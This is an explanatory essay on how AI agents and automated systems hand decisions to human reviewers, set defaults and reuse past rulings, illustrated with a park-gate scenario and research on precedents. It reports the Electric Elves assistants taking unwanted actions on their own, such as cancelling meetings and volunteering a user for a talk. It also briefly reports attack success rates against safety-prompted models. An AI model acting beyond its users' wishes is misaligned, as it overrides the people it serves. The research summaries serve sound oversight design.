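Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, suggests sorting actions by whether another action can reverse them fully, partly or not at all. An agent would need explicit permission for any action that can't be reversed, such as sending an email. For the others, the designer pairs each action with one that undoes it, so that the system can work backwards through the actions it has taken if the answer turns out to be no.

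A system may be able to undo an action but not its consequences. Suppose an agent at a bank suspects fraud and freezes an account while it waits for a reviewer. The bank can lift the freeze instantly, but if a rent payment failed over the weekend and the customer lost their tenancy as a result, unfreezing the account won't restore the tenancy. The designer therefore has to know both how to undo a step and how long it can stay in place before it causes lasting harm.

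### Setting a default in advance

If nobody answers by a deadline, a system can follow a default that someone chose beforehand. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a draft standard for messages between people and AI agents that includes such defaults. In its example, a customer with two open orders asks to cancel one without saying which. The agent sends a brief question, called a "whisper", with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default.

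The protocol also distinguishes silence from abstention. A participant who shouldn't decide can say so and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence or lack of authority. If a participant doesn't respond, the system should try anyone else who is qualified, but if the participant lacks authority, it should look for someone who has it.

Tallam handles unanswered requests in several ways. A "pause" can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes where it stopped, though later checks may still block it. In an "escalation", the agent waits for a person or another authority, with no stated deadline. In a "deferral", the agent waits for a condition to be met, and if the deadline passes first, the system re-evaluates the case and often pauses or escalates it. An unanswered escalation could therefore leave an agent waiting forever unless the operator adds a limit, while an expired pause could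 let it continue without an answer. Both proposals are early, and neither has data on how well defaults work when people miss deadlines.

To choose a default, the designer needs to know which mistake would do more harm and how soon. The default also has to be hard to exploit once people learn what it is. If a shop's agent grants refunds whenever no reviewer answers within ten minutes, a fraudster can file claims at three in the morning, when reviewers are unlikely to be working.

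### The office assistants that waited, then acted

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents an early attempt to choose between waiting and acting. It describes Electric Elves, a system that helped the researchers' group at the University of Southern California reschedule meetings, order lunch and find speakers. Each person had a software assistant called Friday, which learned from past choices when to act and when to ask, but the assistants handled both waiting and acting badly.

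At first, a Friday assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for the answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It also cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from earlier examples. In another case, a Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

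Scerri and colleagues concluded that an assistant needs a planned sequence of moves, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. It can ask someone, wait for a set time, change the plan to buy more time, pass the decision to someone else, or decide alone. They write H(5)A for a strategy that gives a human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. If T is the time limit, the expected value of such a strategy is

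$$\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt+\left(1-\int_0^T P(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A(T)-W(T)]$$

Here P(t) describes how likely the person is to answer at time t, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the person's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from having no decision until t. The left part covers answers that arrive in time, and the right part covers cases the agent decides at the limit. The agent should eventually take back control if the expected loss from waiting longer ever exceeds the benefit of getting the person's decision instead of its own.

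The best time limit depends heavily on how quickly people answer. Users took five minutes on average when Friday reached them at their workstations, but an hour on a handheld device. Suppose a user's decision is worth 10 points more than the agent's, and each minute of waiting loses 1 point. At the workstation, another minute of waiting gains about 2 points on average, a fifth of the 10, so the agent should wait. On the handheld it gains only about 0.17, so the agent should decide at once. A five-minute limit would therefore be too short at the workstation and too long on the handheld.

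If these rates never change, the agent should either act immediately or wait however long it takes. A time limit makes sense when something changes during the wait, for example when delay becomes more disruptive as people gather in the meeting room.

Postponing the meeting does some harm but reduces the harm of further waiting. In Scerri and colleagues' main example, it helped most when the chance of an answer was neither very low nor very high. If the chance was low, the extra time was probably wasted, and if it was high, the answer would have come soon anyway. A system that plans the whole sequence also avoids the 50 postponements, since it can replace them with one longer delay.

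The revised system made thousands of such decisions over several months, and the researchers judged them consistently sensible. The researchers had designed the system and were also users of it, so their judgment is fairly weak evidence. Some users wanted firmer control, and the researchers let them forbid particular actions outright.

### An ambulance and an absent warden

Suppose an ambulance with its blue light off reaches the park gate while the warden is at lunch. The gate's program estimates a 70% chance of an emergency. The council considers it as bad to admit an ambulance without good reason as to delay an emergency by 120 seconds. Opening the barrier without asking is therefore as bad, on average, as 36 seconds of emergency delay (30% of 120). Each second of waiting adds an average of 0.7 seconds of emergency delay.

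The warden is at the desk 90% of the time and then answers correctly after an average of 20 seconds, with the same chance of answering in each second of waiting. A warden who is away doesn't answer, and the gate can't detect whether the warden is there. The table gives the expected loss from each strategy, measured in seconds of emergency delay.

| Strategy | Warden at desk | Warden away | Average |
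|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Ask, then open after 53 seconds | 16 | 73 | 21 |
| Ask, then open after 5 minutes | 14 | 246 | 37 |
| Ask and wait for an answer | 14 | No limit | No limit |

The best limit is 53 seconds because the longer the warden takes to reply, the more likely it is that they are away. After 53 seconds without a reply, the chance that the warden is at the desk has fallen from 90% to 39%. The chance of an answer in the next second is about 2%, and an answer would save 36 seconds, so the expected saving is 0.7 seconds. That is barely enough to justify waiting another second. A five-minute limit is slightly worse than never asking.

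The gate can also wait longer if it lets the crew walk in with their equipment, which its rules already allow. If this halves the loss from delay, the gate can wait about 72 seconds before opening to the ambulance. Alternatively, it can pass the decision to a council clerk. If the clerk is as likely as the warden to be available, and as quick, the gate should try the clerk after about 31 seconds, because asking the clerk has an expected loss of 21 seconds, compared with 36 for opening the barrier. The cheapest improvement may be a switch that the warden flips on leaving the desk, so that the gate doesn't waste time on a question nobody will see.

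Even with this arithmetic, the gate may waive the ban on vehicles only if the council has authorized it beforehand, through a default such as "admit an ambulance if no reviewer answers within 53 seconds". For the army truck with the memorial, the council could sensibly choose the opposite default and keep the barrier down, because the driver can come back tomorrow.

### Reviewing the decision afterwards

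A person who couldn't answer in time can still review what the system did. The robotaxi and truck companies all told the senator that they log remote assistance sessions or review them later. May Mobility wrote that it turns mishandled sessions into simulations for training, and Waymo wrote that an agent who makes a mistake loses certification until retrained. These measures can improve later decisions, and review can also repair some of the harm already done, for example by recovering a mistaken refund or inviting back a visitor whom the gate wrongly turned away.

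Suppose an automated gate gets no answer from its warden in time and, by default, keeps out an ambulance called for a jogger. If the warden reads the gate's log every evening, he can correct the default before it causes the same mistake for more than a day, but the jogger may already have died. A plan to review decisions later therefore doesn't justify letting a system act alone when the harm would be permanent.

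Reviewers also need a log of whether a person or a default made each decision, and what information was available at the time. May Mobility, for instance, doesn't keep the raw data that it streams to its agents, but it does record their screens. Even a complete log may not show the harm a decision caused. The gate's log shows a vehicle that the rules exclude and a barrier that stayed down whether the refusal was right or wrong, so the warden would have to ask the ambulance service to find out about the jogger.

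## Can one answer settle later cases?

If the warden decides that a cyclist may enter the park but the gate doesn't store the answer, the gate will send the warden the same question about the next cyclist. With 300 cyclists a day, that is almost 110,000 questions a year. If the gate can reuse answers, the number of questions depends on the number of different kinds of case, which usually grows much more slowly than the number of arrivals. Likewise, an agent queries its mentor less and less often only because old answers cover new inputs.

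Suppose the warden admits a slow motorised wheelchair whose rider has no disability pass. The gate could store only the verdict and a description of the case. It could also store the warden's reason, "because the rider needs it". Or the council could amend the rule so that "vehicle" no longer includes motorised wheelchairs.

The verdict alone covers few later cases, because it doesn't identify which features of the wheelchair mattered. Amending the rule would cover every motorised wheelchair, including one that can go 30 kilometres an hour. An amendment also requires authority over the rules, which the warden probably doesn't have. Rewording a rule can also change what it requires, as happened with some of the rewritten principles for Claude. A stored reason covers more cases than a verdict and doesn't change the rule.

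### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty developed a model of precedent that defines exactly what a stored reason settles. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets it out. A factor is a fact that favours one side. A decided case consists of the factors present, X, the outcome, s, and the reason, R, which is a set of factors that favour s. The decision ranks the reason that prevailed above every reason available to the losing side. If $X^{\bar s}$ is the set of factors in the case that opposed the outcome, and V is a set of factors that favour it, then V outranks U whenever

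$$U\subseteq X^{\bar s}\quad\text{and}\quad R\subseteq V$$

The right-hand condition means that a reason doesn't get weaker when more factors join it on the same side.

The program tests a new case by trying each outcome. An outcome is permissible if at least one reason for it would not contradict the existing rankings. A reason contradicts them if it would put U above V when an earlier decision put V above U. If only one outcome is permissible, past decisions settle the case. If both are permissible, the case is a candidate for escalation, and the program can apply the cost threshold to it.

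The wheelchair's motor counted against admitting it, while its low speed and the rider's need counted in favour. The warden gave need as the reason, so need now outranks a motor. The table shows what this implies for four later arrivals.

| Later arrival | For refusing | For admitting | With the reason stored | With only the verdict stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow motorised scooter, rider needs it | Motor | Need, slow | Admit | Admit |
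| Motorised wheelchair at jogging pace, rider needs it | Motor | Need | Admit | Open |
| Slow motorised scooter, hired for fun | Motor | Slow | Open | Open |
| Fast motorised tricycle, rider needs it | Motor, fast | Need | Open | Open |

Refusing the wheelchair at jogging pace would rank a motor above need, which contradicts the first decision. Its speed doesn't matter, because the warden never mentioned speed. The last column follows what Horty called the result model, which ignores reasons. It requires the same outcome only when the new case is at least as strong as the old one, meaning it has every factor that favoured the outcome and no new factor against it. The faster wheelchair lacks one of the original factors, slowness, so the old decision doesn't cover it.

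The first decision doesn't settle whether to admit the tricycle, because it didn't involve weighing need against speed. The warden could admit it, ranking need above a motor and speed combined, or refuse it, ranking speed above need. Both choices are consistent with ranking need above a motor.

Suppose the warden refuses the tricycle "because it is fast". That also settles the cases of the next fast motorised tricycle and a racing handcycle with no motor, even if their riders need them, because the warden's reason was only speed. If the warden had said "because it is fast and has a motor", the handcycle case would still be undecided. As Mullins notes, a reason that lists more factors constrains fewer later decisions.

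### Collections of cases for language models

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed guiding AI systems with a collection of judged cases alongside general principles. They started with 33 requests for legal advice, many of them from Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified what would affect the right response, such as where a company operates or whether its users include children. These "dimensions" serve much the same purpose as Horty's factors. GPT-4 then wrote variations of each request along each dimension, and members of the public would rate five kinds of response to each variation. These include a follow-up question and a refusal that refers the user to a professional, so the repository can record when a system should ask or abstain. The paper doesn't test whether this process improves a model's behaviour.

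*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for using cases because people can sometimes agree about a case when they can't agree about a principle. This argument applies especially well to unsettled cases. A council split over what "vehicle" means may still be unanimous about the wheelchair.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared deciding from past cases with deciding from written rules. The tasks were to decide whether three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment, and to predict how toxic two groups of people would find a post. A search retrieved 15 similar past cases, a person or a language model marked the ones that applied, and the program derived the new decision from those. For four of the five communities and groups, using past cases matched the recorded decisions more often than applying the written rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and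 21 to 33 for language models.

The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the past cases, which they were free to depart from. In those four groups, these free verdicts were not measurably more accurate than verdicts based on the rules, so past decisions apparently helped there only when they were binding. In the fifth group, free verdicts brought a clear gain and binding ones brought none. The experiment had 95 participants and scored them on whether they reproduced existing decisions, so it is a better test of consistency than of how to decide new cases.

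Cases may also help with safety training, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared a long safety code with a short one accompanied by illustrative cases. The version with cases did better on harmful requests for all three models they prompted. But for two of the models, one kind of attack succeeded more often with either version than with no safety prompt. With Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 44% of the time without a prompt, 78% with the long code and 72% with cases. When the researchers trained this model instead of prompting it, the success rate fell to 38% with the code and 30% with cases. The two versions also differed in length, so it's unclear how much the cases contributed. The models are also old and small by current standards.

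### Models that misuse precedents

A language model given past cases in its prompt may not use them as a careful judge would. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 65 borderline requests for refunds, repairs and the like under nine public policies. In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. Each request came with three near-copies as past cases, and the researchers varied the facts and the recorded outcomes separately.

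Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Some of that increase is sound reasoning from precedent. If Airbnb refunds a guest whose shower sprays slightly to one side, a guest with no hot water surely has a claim too. But correctly denying the first guest a refund shouldn't count against the second, whose claim is stronger. DeepSeek nevertheless approved only 32% of the requests when it saw three weaker claims marked as denied, compared with 52% when it saw no past cases.

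A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect of the recorded outcomes from 39 points to 22. Three other models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, also followed the recorded outcomes. The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not, but the facts of the past cases still affected them. When the researchers removed the outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing strong claims than after seeing weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. For example, ten minutes of hot water may seem like a minor inconvenience compared with a guest having no running water.

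Even when a keyword search supplied correctly decided past cases, Opus agreed with a panel of human judges about 20 percentage points less often than when it saw no cases, and Sol about 15 points less often. That comparison covers only 39 requests, and the researchers wrote the past cases themselves, so real records might have a smaller effect.

These results suggest splitting the work between a language model, which could list the factors in a new case, and an ordinary program, which could check them against the stored rankings. The program's result would not depend on how minor a problem looks next to another one. A person could inspect the list of factors, though the language model could still get them wrong.

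### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board decides a few cases partly to influence many others. It is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, the board received 558,235 appeals that year and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

Because the Oversight Board decides so few cases, its choice of cases matters a great deal. Its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* favours cases that will have an impact as precedents, matter to public debate and affect many people, and aims for a spread of regions and languages. In an early presentation, the Board said that a committee selects each case and a five-member panel decides it within 90 days. Ninety days is far too slow for a car waiting for an answer, but reasonable for a question that will come up thousands of times.

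An Oversight Board ruling binds Meta on the content in question unless following it could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024). In a recent case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board found that Meta should remove a deepfake because it contained hate speech against refugees. The Board relies mostly on recommendations about Meta's rules to influence other posts. Meta must respond to these within 60 days, but they are not binding, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

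By August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. It counts 74% of them as implemented, in progress or covered by work that Meta says it already does. Published evidence shows that Meta has fully implemented 60 and partly implemented another 47, together about a third of the total.

Some recommendations have clearly affected many posts. After a 2022 case about a video of a sexual assault in India, the Board asked Meta to allow some posts of this kind when shared to raise awareness. Over three months from December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria, including some that it would previously have removed. The Board also persuaded Meta to relax its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other word. Widely viewed posts containing it then rose by 19.5%. This figure is weaker evidence because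 the Board compared two periods without a control group, and events in the news could also have changed how often people used the word.

The Board's approach does little for most people who appeal. A wrongly removed post stays down unless the Board chooses it or Meta's later changes cover it. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles individual disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But its workload grows with the number of disputes, and it received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

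### What reuse can get wrong

The reason model depends on someone choosing the right factors. Suppose a pass holder who can't walk far drives a two-tonne car up to the gate at walking pace. The car has a motor, is slow and is needed by its driver, so it has the same listed factors as the wheelchair, and the gate has to admit it. Adding "heavy" as a factor against admission reopens the case, but someone has to think of it first. A picture also can't show need, so the rider has to report it, and "need" has open texture too. A visitor whose sore knee makes walking painful but possible may or may not need a scooter.

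Reviewers also contradict one another. If a second warden refuses a motorised wheelchair "because it has a motor", the stored decisions rank need above a motor in one case and below it in another. The reason model defines which decisions are permissible only when past decisions are consistent, so it can no longer guide the gate. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a similar example where two conflicting precedents require opposite outcomes in a third case. The gate can catch most such conflicts by checking each new decision against the earlier ones before storing it. When it finds a conflict, it can show the warden the earlier case, and the warden may then change the decision or point out a difference that the list of factors missed.

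A later warden can also narrow an old decision without openly rejecting it. The first wheelchair was slow, so a warden who dislikes the ruling might say that it only ever applied to slow wheelchairs. Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation". He shows that if courts could do it without limit, the reason model would collapse into the result model, and the reasons courts give would no longer constrain anyone. He argues that restrictive reinterpretation is better seen as a limited form of overruling. At the gate, that would mean letting someone narrow a stored reason only if they also have the authority to overrule it.

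Even a good decision can become outdated. A council that refused electric scooters when they were rare and dangerous might want to admit them once they are slower and half the town rides one. People stop raising a question once there is an answer for it at the gate, so the warden may not notice that the answer is outdated.

The most serious risk is that the gate keeps applying a mistaken answer. A stored ruling affects everyone who comes later, as well as the group waiting when it was made. A bad ruling that affects 20 arrivals a day causes 7,300 errors a year if nobody corrects it, but a single correction fixes every later case.

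### Limits on a stored answer

The simplest protection is a narrow holding, a reason that lists every factor the reviewer relied on. A warden who is unsure whether speed mattered can say "because the rider needs it and it is slow". That leaves the case of the wheelchair at jogging pace undecided, so the gate refers it to the warden. Narrow reasons lead to more referrals, so they make most sense for the first few cases of a new kind. Once the answers form a pattern, the warden can give a broader reason or ask the council to amend the rule.

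Appeals catch mistakes that hurt someone. Even if only one in a hundred wrongly refused people complains, a ruling that wrongly keeps out 20 people a day has a 95% chance of drawing a complaint within 15 days. Appeals only work if the gate shows visitors which earlier decision it applied and how to challenge it. They are much worse at catching wrongful admissions, because the person admitted has no reason to complain and other visitors may never learn why a motorcycle was on the path.

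Giving rulings an expiry date would help catch some of the bad ones that appeals miss. If rulings lapse after six months, the same bad ruling can cause at most about 3,600 wrongful admissions before someone looks at it again. The warden should probably decide the case again before seeing the old answer, since a reviewer who sees it first may just renew it. Rulings on matters that change quickly, such as new kinds of vehicle, need shorter limits than rulings on wheelchairs.

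Finally, each stored answer should include who gave it and where it applies. The warden's ruling on the wheelchair might apply at the gate he supervises, while a council ruling applies at every gate and overrides his. A full entry could record that the warden admitted a slow motorised wheelchair on 3 May because its rider needed it, that the ruling applies at the north gate until 3 November, and that the council clerk hears appeals.
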